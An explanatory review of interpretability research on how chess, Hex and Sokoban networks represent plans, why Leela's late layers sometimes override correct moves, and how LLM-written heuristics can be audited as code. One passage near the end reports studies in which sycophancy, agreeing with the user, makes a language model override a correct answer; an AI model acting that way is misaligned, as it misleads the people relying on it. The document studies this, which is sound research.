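A *probe* is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network detects when the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, labels each one by whether the threat exists, and trains the probe to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe is also accurate on new positions, the activations contain information about the threat.

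The probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may have computed the threat itself from the positions of the pieces. To guard against this, researchers keep the probe simple and train a second one on the raw board or on an untrained network's activations. The second probe should do much worse. The first probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies a mate threat, such as an exposed king. Even if the activations do encode the threat, later layers may not use it.

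To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces some activations from one run with those from another. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, illustrate it with a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. They make a second version of the position, changed on h6 so that the knight move no longer works, and run the network on both. Then they copy the activations for one square, such as h4, from the second run into the first. If the network now gives the knight move a much lower probability, its choice depended on information stored at h4.

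*Ablation* removes part of the network's calculation, usually by setting numbers to zero. In the same puzzle, a researcher can zero the number that controls how much information one part of the network carries from h4 to g6, then check whether the network still proposes the knight move.

These tests can also mislead. The altered activations may form a combination that the network never produces by itself, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the information in question. If the network stores the same information in several places, changing it in one place may have no effect.

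### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The earlier studies relied mainly on probes. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it was unclear whether its network had learned anything that a chess player would recognise. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for more than 100 concepts, ranging from whether a player still has both bishops to Stockfish 8's overall score for a position. They probed each of the network's 20 layers at many points during training, using positions from human games. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

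Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the raw board, and most of the improvement came early in training. After 64,000 of a million training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards predicted Stockfish's score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The probes' accuracy on mate threats rose steadily through the layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was computing at least one of the opponent's possible moves without help from the tree search.

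In 12 positions, the probe predicted a score far more favourable to White than Stockfish's actual score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

For some concepts, including threats and the balance of pieces, probe accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed this information. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

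McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the network used these concepts. They explain that changing the position is a poor way to test this, because one change can alter two concepts at once. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board of hexagonal cells. One of their nine concepts was the *bridge*, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other, so the two pieces are effectively connected. For each concept, they trained probes on 2,500 boards. They also trained control probes on boards with the cells shuffled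 in a fixed way. This shuffling keeps the same information but removes the patterns that matter in Hex. To test play, they built 100 positions per concept. In most of these, the program wins if it uses the concept correctly and loses if it doesn't.

The program began to pass the tests of play before the probe results began to improve, and it passed them with search before the policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later. This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to predict the search's visit counts. But saying that the search discovers a concept may be too strong, because the test positions are close to the end of the game and a search can find the winning reply by trying it, without recognising a bridge. The study also used different measures for play and for the probes,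 which makes small differences in timing hard to interpret.

AlphaZero never fully learned to avoid *dead cells*, where a piece of either colour can't affect the result. At the end of training, it still filled one in about a quarter of the tests. A human teacher would call this a wasted move, but it doesn't change AlphaZero's result if the game is already decided. The network may therefore lack a concept that people find useful simply because training didn't reward learning it.

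Probes of this kind can find only what a researcher has already defined. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes their method as a comparison between positions along the best line of play and positions along inferior lines. A probe learns to use the network's activations to distinguish the two groups, and whatever separates them is a candidate concept. If a grandmaster learns to solve positions with such a concept, it is useful to people, but AlphaZero's own choices may still have depended on something else.

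Poupart's own method doesn't need labelled concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. The contrastive version, which Poupart applied to Leela Chess Zero, takes a good continuation and a worse one from the same position. It divides the features into a shared group, *c*, and a distinguishing group, *d*, and training reduces

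Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ · d⁻|

where + marks the good continuation and − the worse one. The first sum is zero when the shared features are the same in both, and the second is zero when no distinguishing feature is active in both.

Poupart identified features that seemed to respond to king safety or rook threats, but the evidence that the method isolates planning is weak. A probe that used the distinguishing features to tell good continuations from worse ones scored 0.566, where 1 is perfect, and one that used the shared features scored 0.537. The paper's text reports the better result for the shared features, which contradicts its table. Poupart also didn't test whether altering the features changed Leela's moves.

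### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues did make such changes. They studied Leela's policy network without its tree search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network is a strong player even without search. A program that used a slightly smaller policy network and no search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Most positions don't require a player to look ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also removed puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves less than 50 per cent, because a network that misses the solution may not represent it. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the opponent's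 reply was fairly obvious, which left 22,500.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that made Leela rate the correct move much lower but barely changed the rating from a smaller, weaker network. This focuses the test on what Leela detects and the weaker network misses. They then patched the activations for one square at a time, which is easy to do because Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

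The most important square changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was the altered square, and in the last layers it was the first move's landing square. In between, the third move's landing square became important. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and these two landing squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37.

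The network has 360 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect.

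Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. A "knight head", for example, connects squares that are a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from the third move's landing square, only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. This prevented the network from using what that piece could do from its new square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

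Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations and the first move's landing square. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. Probes trained in the same way on a copy of the network with random weights scored 15 per cent, so most of the probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

The three kinds of evidence support each other. The probe finds the later move in the activations, patching shows that the network's choice depends on what is stored there, and ablation identifies one route by which that information affects the choice. But this evidence comes from a narrow set of positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Most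 effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special connection in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

In positions like these, Leela's prior already reflects a short look-ahead that leaves no visit counts in the search record. An auditor who treats the record as a complete list of what the program considered would miss this look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their experiments explain only good proposals. A failure to propose the right move doesn't necessarily mean the look-ahead failed, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles in which the network finds the solution and then overrides it.

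### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the same network for longer lines and for alternative lines.

Cruz found information about the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low at the seventh move, though still better than on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" is therefore the limit of what a probe can detect in some puzzles. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's first move in most groups of five-move puzzles, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the pattern of landing squares. The head in layer 12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was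 more active in other lines.

Probes could read information about the opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves, from Leela's activations, but this does not show that the network uses it. When these replies landed on different squares from the other moves, patching those squares had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may use the information indirectly, or the replies may be so obvious in these puzzles that they make little difference.

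To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. This is good evidence that it represents a later move in each line, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities must add up to one, and the two moves share nearly all of the total, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the other more likely.

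Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a sacrifice on g6 works with certain arrangements of pieces, and that h4 is one of the squares to check. It would then depend on h4 without working through the moves in order. Some heads follow the movements of particular pieces, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody has described the whole calculation.

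### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban requires longer plans than most chess puzzles, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that learns the game by trial and reward. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. It has no built-in model of what its moves will do and no search program.

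In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict which way a box will next move from each square of the board. Together, these predictions map the routes the boxes will take. On hard levels, the probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to one of the agent's training levels is 30 steps long.

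The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe gave a different answer, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. The table compares four probes. The prediction score, F1, is 100 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the agent's action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
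| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing either had little effect on behaviour. Only edits to the box directions had a strong effect. Many of the box-direction edits that failed would have pushed a box somewhere it could get stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate for box directions rose to 82.5 per cent.

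However, a failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations only for the current square of the box, the target or the agent, so the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. After most edits towards a worse plan, the agent made a better plan as soon as the researchers stopped intervening.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had more success editing the agent's own route. They designed 25 levels, each with a short path and a long one, and rotated and reflected them to make 200. The agent normally takes the short path. At each step, they edited the activations for the short path's squares to indicate that the agent would never go there, and added a direction leading onto the long path. When they edited the third layer, the agent took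 the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of about the same size. In a similar test with a box's route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

Differences in level difficulty and in the extent of the edits probably explain much of the gap between 98.8 and 7.1 per cent. Bush and colleagues changed the plan along a whole path in simple levels with an obvious alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time in hard levels. The two groups also trained their own copies of the network. Both sets of results indicate that box directions influence behaviour, but it is less clear how strongly the agent depends on a plan of its own movements in difficult levels.

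The plan takes time to form. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, their probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well during the wait. The plan seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes switched from a blocked route to a longer one. The agent also appears to have learned to give itself time to plan. Early in some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step incurs a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan grew by about 2 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.4 at similar times in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

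The researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a bidirectional search that extends several parts of the plan in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. It could instead be improving one plan through learned rules of thumb.

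In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that fits parts of both accounts. They found groups of activations that each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square means that the agent will push a box from there in that direction. The network's weights extend these values from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another route can emerge. This is a form of backtracking, though the study explains only part of the network.

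None of these Sokoban agents uses a separate search. Each agent makes the move its network chooses, so no outside program can return to a route the network dropped. The studies are evidence that a network can plan internally, but they don't show how proposals guide a tree search or how often the search corrects them. The Leela experiments are closer to that question because Leela's network normally supplies priors to a search, although the researchers switched that search off.

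### Beyond small games

The methods apply more widely than the findings. Anyone with access to a network's activations can train probes, patch and ablate. Jenner and colleagues' way of choosing test cases could also be useful elsewhere, because it needs only a stronger network, a weaker one and a set of problems with known answers. Ordinary conversations and open research questions don't have known answers, so it would be harder to tell whether a network had represented the right continuation.

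Board games also make it unusually easy to know where in a network to look for a planned move. In Leela and the Sokoban agents, the activations for a square mostly describe that square, so researchers could guess where a future move would be stored. Proofs and business plans have no such layout, and a language model can express the same next step in many different sentences. Researchers who decoded hidden vectors in small language models relied on a similar advantage, since arithmetic problems have subtotals they could look for.

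Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network with a different design. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models, and note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They cite Pal and colleagues (2023), who could partly predict a language model's later words from its activations earlier in the text. That study did not focus on whether those activations influenced the model's next word.

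## Does finding the mechanism tell us what the network will propose?

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments, using puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In thousands of these puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first and the look-ahead seems to work normally, but the final output ranks another move higher. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and confirmed it was active would have predicted the wrong proposal.

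### Reading a move from every layer

Each of Leela's 15 layers adds its results to the activations it receives, and an output stage turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The *logit lens*, a method introduced for language models in 2020, passes a middle layer's activations straight to the output stage. This shows which moves the network would give the highest probabilities if it stopped at that layer.

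The shortcut doesn't work directly on Leela, because Leela also rescales the activations after every addition, and its output stage was trained on activations that had gone through all of these rescaling steps. Sandmann and colleagues therefore send a middle layer's activations through the remaining layers, keeping the rescaling but setting everything those layers would add to zero. They also remove the constant offsets from the rescaling steps, though keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Other researchers instead train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but this would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues are looking for.

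To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers entered each layer, numbered 0 to 14, in a tournament as if it were a separate chess program. Layer 0 had a rating of 609, layers 6 to 10 were between about 1,000 and 1,080, layer 13 reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268. A player rated 600 above its opponent normally takes about 97 per cent of the points, so the last layer greatly improves Leela's play, even though it also spoils some correct answers.

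### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

The researchers filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but then kept only those where the right first move ranks first at some middle layer and not in the final output. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent, which suggests that it can follow the solution once the first move has been played. This left 8,648 puzzles, which the paper calls *forgotten puzzles*.

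In one of them, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table compares this move's probability with that of a bishop sacrifice on h2 in a puzzle that Leela solves.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (forgotten) | Bishop to h2 (solved) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 67.0% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 92.9% |

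In the first puzzle, the final output gives the highest probability, 37.0 per cent, to a queen retreat to c8. Stockfish rates the position after the retreat as almost five pawns worse for Black. In the second puzzle, the last layers raise the probability of the right move, even though it also gives up a piece.

The right move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles. In the rest, it has lost its lead before the last step.

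A separate set of 10,000 puzzles, which didn't go through these filters, gives an idea of how common the problem is. Leela solved 88.6 per cent of them. The paper's other figures for this set imply that roughly 450 of the 1,140 or so failures were forgotten puzzles, and that no layer solved the rest. Puzzles are unusual positions, so the rate in ordinary games could be quite different.

### Is the look-ahead still working?

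Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the layer 12 connection between that square and the first move's landing square reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, as it had in the original study. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the right move's probability starts lower and has less room to fall.

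These tests establish that the look-ahead is active, but not that it caused the right move to rank first in the middle layers. In the f1 puzzle, four queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability at layer 0, before the connection in layer 12 can have any effect. The network seems at that point to give high probability to queen captures in general, and one of them happens to be right. By layer 12 it has singled out the right one, which is better evidence that it has solved the puzzle.

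The researchers tested this more directly on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led at layer 13. Removing the layer 12 connection made the right move lose its lead in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all 4,095 other connections of the same head. When they also removed a similar connection in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a control. They treat these figures as lower limits because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, for more than half of these puzzles, the experiment doesn't show that the right move led because of look-ahead.

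Whether the word "algorithm" in the paper's title is accurate also depends on how one interprets the earlier experiments. Cruz couldn't rule out that the look-ahead is sophisticated pattern matching. If it is, one learned habit is overriding another in these puzzles, rather than overriding a calculation. Leela's move would be equally hard for a person to predict in either case.

### What the value estimate shows

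Leela's value estimate usually identifies the move that its policy drops. When the network evaluates the position after each legal move, it rates the position after the right move highest in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, it gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the capture and 0.3 per cent after the retreat to c8.

This doesn't mean that the network contradicts itself about a single position. Before the first move, it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent in the solved ones. The reason is that a value estimate should match the average result of the moves that the policy is likely to choose:

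V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

where *π(m)* is the probability of move *m* and each *V* is from the same player's point of view. Calculated this way, the average winning chance in the forgotten puzzles is 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate. The right move contributes 12.8 of these 23 points, because the policy gives it an average probability of 16.9 per cent and it wins about 75.7 per cent of the time. The low estimate before the move therefore reflects the policy's tendency to miss it.

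An auditor can use this to find suspicious proposals without examining the network's internals. The auditor runs the network once per legal move, usually 30 to 40 times in chess, and compares the prior with the values after each move, much as Grupen and colleagues compared policy and value in smaller games. The check probably works better on these puzzles than it would on Leela's mistakes in general, because the researchers selected positions where Leela handles the rest of the solution well.

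### A late preference for safe moves

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice: the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. The solution's first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of the puzzles, but Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety too strongly.

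To test this, they used the hand-written terms with which Stockfish 8 scores a position, such as king safety and threats. For each term *c*, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it:

preference = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that raises king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 0.3 to one that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent's king and made threats. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

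This is a general trend, so it doesn't show what happened in any one puzzle. The researchers therefore changed the preference and checked whether the right moves returned. This is called *steering*. For a given term and layer, they calculated which direction of change in the activations would most increase the final preference for that term. They then added a multiple of this direction at every square:

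new activations = old activations + α · (average size of activations) · direction

A negative *α* weakens the preference. The best setting on the 10,000 general puzzles was an *α* of −0.5 at layer 13 for the term that measures the opponent's threats, which made Leela put less weight on reducing those threats. The added vector is half as long as an average activation vector, so this is a substantial change to the network.

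Steering raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, on puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the steering strength. After removing 53 forgotten puzzles that also appeared in the general set, they applied the same setting to the rest and recovered 71.7 per cent. Fifty random directions, with strengths chosen in the same way, did much worse on average. When the researchers let the procedure choose among all the Stockfish terms and layers, it picked a safety-related term in all 200 random splits of the data.

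With steering, Leela solved 519 general puzzles that it had previously missed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. Weakening Leela's caution can be harmful in positions where caution is right, and aggression works more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions. The tournament didn't include a steered version, so the gain on puzzles doesn't show that steering would make Leela a better player.

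It is also uncertain how precisely the steering acts on caution. With steering, the network solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. The steering must do more than undo an override, because the second group had no earlier correct answer to restore. Perhaps it simply makes captures and checks more likely. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Terms that distinguish them better tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

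Stockfish's terms are human approximations, and Leela may represent safety in some other way. Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't described how the network implements the preference. The steering test supports their explanation but doesn't identify the connections that lower the right move's probability. They ran the causal tests on one network, though they also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

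### The cost to a search

Leela learns its policy from the visit counts of its own searches, so training might have taught it to avoid these moves. To test this, the researchers ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. The search gave the right move 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, and gave it the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to favour the right moves. The researchers think the positions probably never came up, and that a preference suited to ordinary positions carried over to puzzles where it fails.

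The training search is especially good at correcting the prior because one setting treats every untried move at the root as a certain win. Even a move with a tiny prior therefore gets at least one visit in practice. The network then evaluates the position after the move, and this estimate is usually accurate. In most of the 49 puzzles that the training search still got wrong, the network rated the position after the right move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

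In normal play, Leela doesn't make this optimistic assumption, so a low prior delays the right move for longer. Sandmann and colleagues compared the ordinary engine with one that took its priors from layer 13 but was otherwise identical. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which each engine played the right first move. The search budget is the maximum number of positions in the tree. With a budget of one, the engine plays the policy's first choice.

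| Search budget | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 99.98 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | >99.99 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | >99.99 | 99.9 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.97 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.99 |

The 0 and 100 per cent in the first row follow from how the researchers selected the puzzles. With a larger search budget, the ordinary engine solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles. On the 23,601 solved puzzles, the final layer reduces the search needed, but this advantage has almost disappeared by 32 positions.

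With a budget of 8, the layer 13 priors solve more puzzles across both sets combined, about 92 per cent compared with 88 per cent. That comparison depends on the mix of puzzles, and the tournament shows that layer 13 is much weaker in whole games played without search.

The experiment tested only the first move from the root, where Leela can examine 2,048 positions quickly. It doesn't measure how often the search misjudges a line because the network gives a low prior to a sacrifice further along it, where visits are scarce.

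### Similar overrides in language models

Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar pattern in language models. In Halawi and colleagues (2024), false examples in the prompt led late layers to override correct answers that were readable from middle layers. Wang and colleagues (2026) report that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, causes a similar override. In both cases something in the prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas Leela prefers safety without such prompting.

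Late layers don't always change the ranking of moves much. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that the early layers of a chess-playing language model already identify moves that the final layer ranks highly. In Leela, however, the rankings at middle layers usually have little in common with the final one until about layer 12. So an auditor can't assume that middle layers are equally informative in every network.

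An override could be harder to correct in a reasoning model than in Leela. Leela's tree search can evaluate the position after a neglected move and then give that move more visits. A reasoning model is usually trained by having it write several complete chains of thought for a problem and making the steps in successful chains more likely. If a learned preference leaves each attempt a 1 per cent chance of success, 16 attempts will all fail about 85 per cent of the time, leaving no successful chain to learn from. Sandmann and colleagues base this argument on how the training works, and leave open whether such overrides affect mathematical reasoning.

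## Which designs make a learned proposal easier to check?

Leela's proposals are hard to predict even for researchers who have found its look-ahead mechanism. Two kinds of design avoid some of this difficulty. In one, a language model writes the guidance as a program that people can read, and the search runs without the model. In the other, a fast model proposes actions, and the system accepts a proposal only if a slower model produces the same action.

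### Heuristics written as code

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics in Python, each for one *planning domain*, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. The prompt contained a formal definition of the domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. The researchers sent the same prompt 25 times, tested the resulting programs on 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most, using speed to break ties.

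The planner then used this program in a *greedy best-first search*, which keeps a queue of the states it has generated and always expands the one with the lowest estimate. The planner never called the language model again, so the program was the entire learned proposal.

The tests used eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, with 90 new tasks in each, most of them much larger than the training tasks. The table shows how many tasks each heuristic solved with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The FF heuristic comes from the FF planner. The additive heuristic did best of the six standard heuristics that Corrêa and colleagues ran in Fast Downward. The last column shows a leading heuristic trained by statistical methods.

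| Domain | DeepSeek R1's code (Python) | FF (Python) | Additive (C++) | Trained (C++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 66 | 24 | 44 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 22 | 17 | 29 | 31 |
| Floortile | 4 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 32 | 28 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 31 | 33 | 38 |
| Spanner | 70 | 30 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 59 | 29 | 51 | 28 |
| Total | 373 | 243 | 324 | 371 |

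R1's total is impressive because its heuristics ran in a slow planner written for teaching, while the additive and trained heuristics ran in optimised C++. But its lead over the additive heuristic comes from Blocksworld and Spanner. On the other six domains together, R1's heuristics solved 13 fewer tasks than the additive heuristic. Results also depended on the language model. About 8.5 per cent of R1's programs crashed on every training task. For a much smaller model derived from R1, the figure was 64.5 per cent, and its heuristics solved only 214 test tasks.

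### A Blocksworld heuristic by hand

In Blocksworld, an arm moves one block at a time, and lifting a block and setting it down are separate actions. The heuristic selected from R1's 25 programs has two rules:

- For each block that isn't resting on what the goal puts it on, add 2 × (the number of blocks above it + 1).
- If the arm is holding a block, add 1 and leave that block out of the first rule.

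Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, C on D, and D on the table. The estimates for three starting states are:

| State | Estimate | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four blocks on the table | 6 | 6 |
| A on B on C, with D beside them | 6 | 10 |
| The tower upside down, with D on top | 20 | 8 |

The first estimate is exact because A, B and C each need lifting and placing once, and the heuristic adds 2 for each. In the second state, only C rests on the wrong thing, so the heuristic adds 6, which is 2 each for C and the two blocks above it. It leaves out the four actions needed to put B and A back afterwards. In the third state, it counts D four times, once for itself and once for each block underneath, although D has to move only once. A search with the second and third states in its queue would expand the second first, even though the third is closer to the goal.

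The heuristic also misleads a search that starts from the second state. Lifting A lowers the estimate from 6 to 5. The arm can then put A on the table, on D or back on B, and each of these raises the estimate to 6. The state with A in the arm is therefore a *local minimum*, a state from which every next step has a higher estimate. A hill-climbing program, which moves only to states with lower estimates, would stop there. Greedy best-first search continues with the other states in its queue and eventually dismantles the tower.

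Someone reading the code can find and correct both mistakes. One correction is to add 2 for every block that is misplaced or rests on a misplaced block, and another 2 if that block is already above a block it belongs above, because it will have to move twice. This gives 6, 10 and 8, the exact answers for these three states. If a neural network's estimates had the same errors, there would be no comparable line to edit.

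Even with these mistakes, R1's heuristic solved 66 of the 90 Blocksworld tasks, and its plans were consistently shorter than those found with FF. A few bad rankings are therefore not enough reason to reject a heuristic, and its code needs to be tested as well as read.

Reading the code is also safer than reading a description of it. Corrêa and colleagues' summary of this heuristic adds 1 for the misplaced block itself, but the code adds 2. Their prompt asked the models to explain their heuristics in comments, and *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a written justification at the top of the file. Such comments can point a reader to an assumption, but they are the model's own claims. In R1's program for Spanner, where a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts, one comment gives the worker's name as "bob", and the code does depend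 on that name. If a task gave the worker another name, the program would return infinity for every state, which normally means that the goal cannot be reached.

### Valid plans, but not always short or quick ones

The planner itself applies only legal actions and tests for the goal, so every plan it returns is valid, however bad the heuristic is. This property is called *soundness*. A finite but wrong estimate only delays when the planner examines a state, because the state stays in the queue. Keeping it there is a stronger safeguard than the uniform smoothing in the sensor-charging program, which gives a neglected stop only a small chance of entering the candidate set.

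Soundness doesn't guarantee that the search will finish in time or find a short plan. R1's heuristics left 347 of the 720 tasks unsolved. In Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors, the plans became longer than FF's as the tasks grew, and some had as many as 1,500 steps.

Tuisov and colleagues had language models write heuristics in Rust for tasks with numerical quantities. Some of the programs were slow because they did too much computation. In the TPP domain, Anthropic's models wrote elaborate path-finding routines about half the time, and on medium-sized tasks the search ran out of time within a few thousand expansions. Heuristics based on simple grid distance solved 16 of the 20 tasks. An inspector can find this kind of problem by reading the program, but not from a list of its estimates.

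With GPT-4.1 writing up to ten heuristics per task, the system solved 247 of 360 competition tasks, compared with 217 for the best single standard heuristic. A combination of six standard heuristics solved 295, but its designers had chosen those six based on how they performed on the same tasks. About 30 per cent of GPT-4.1's programs did not compile.

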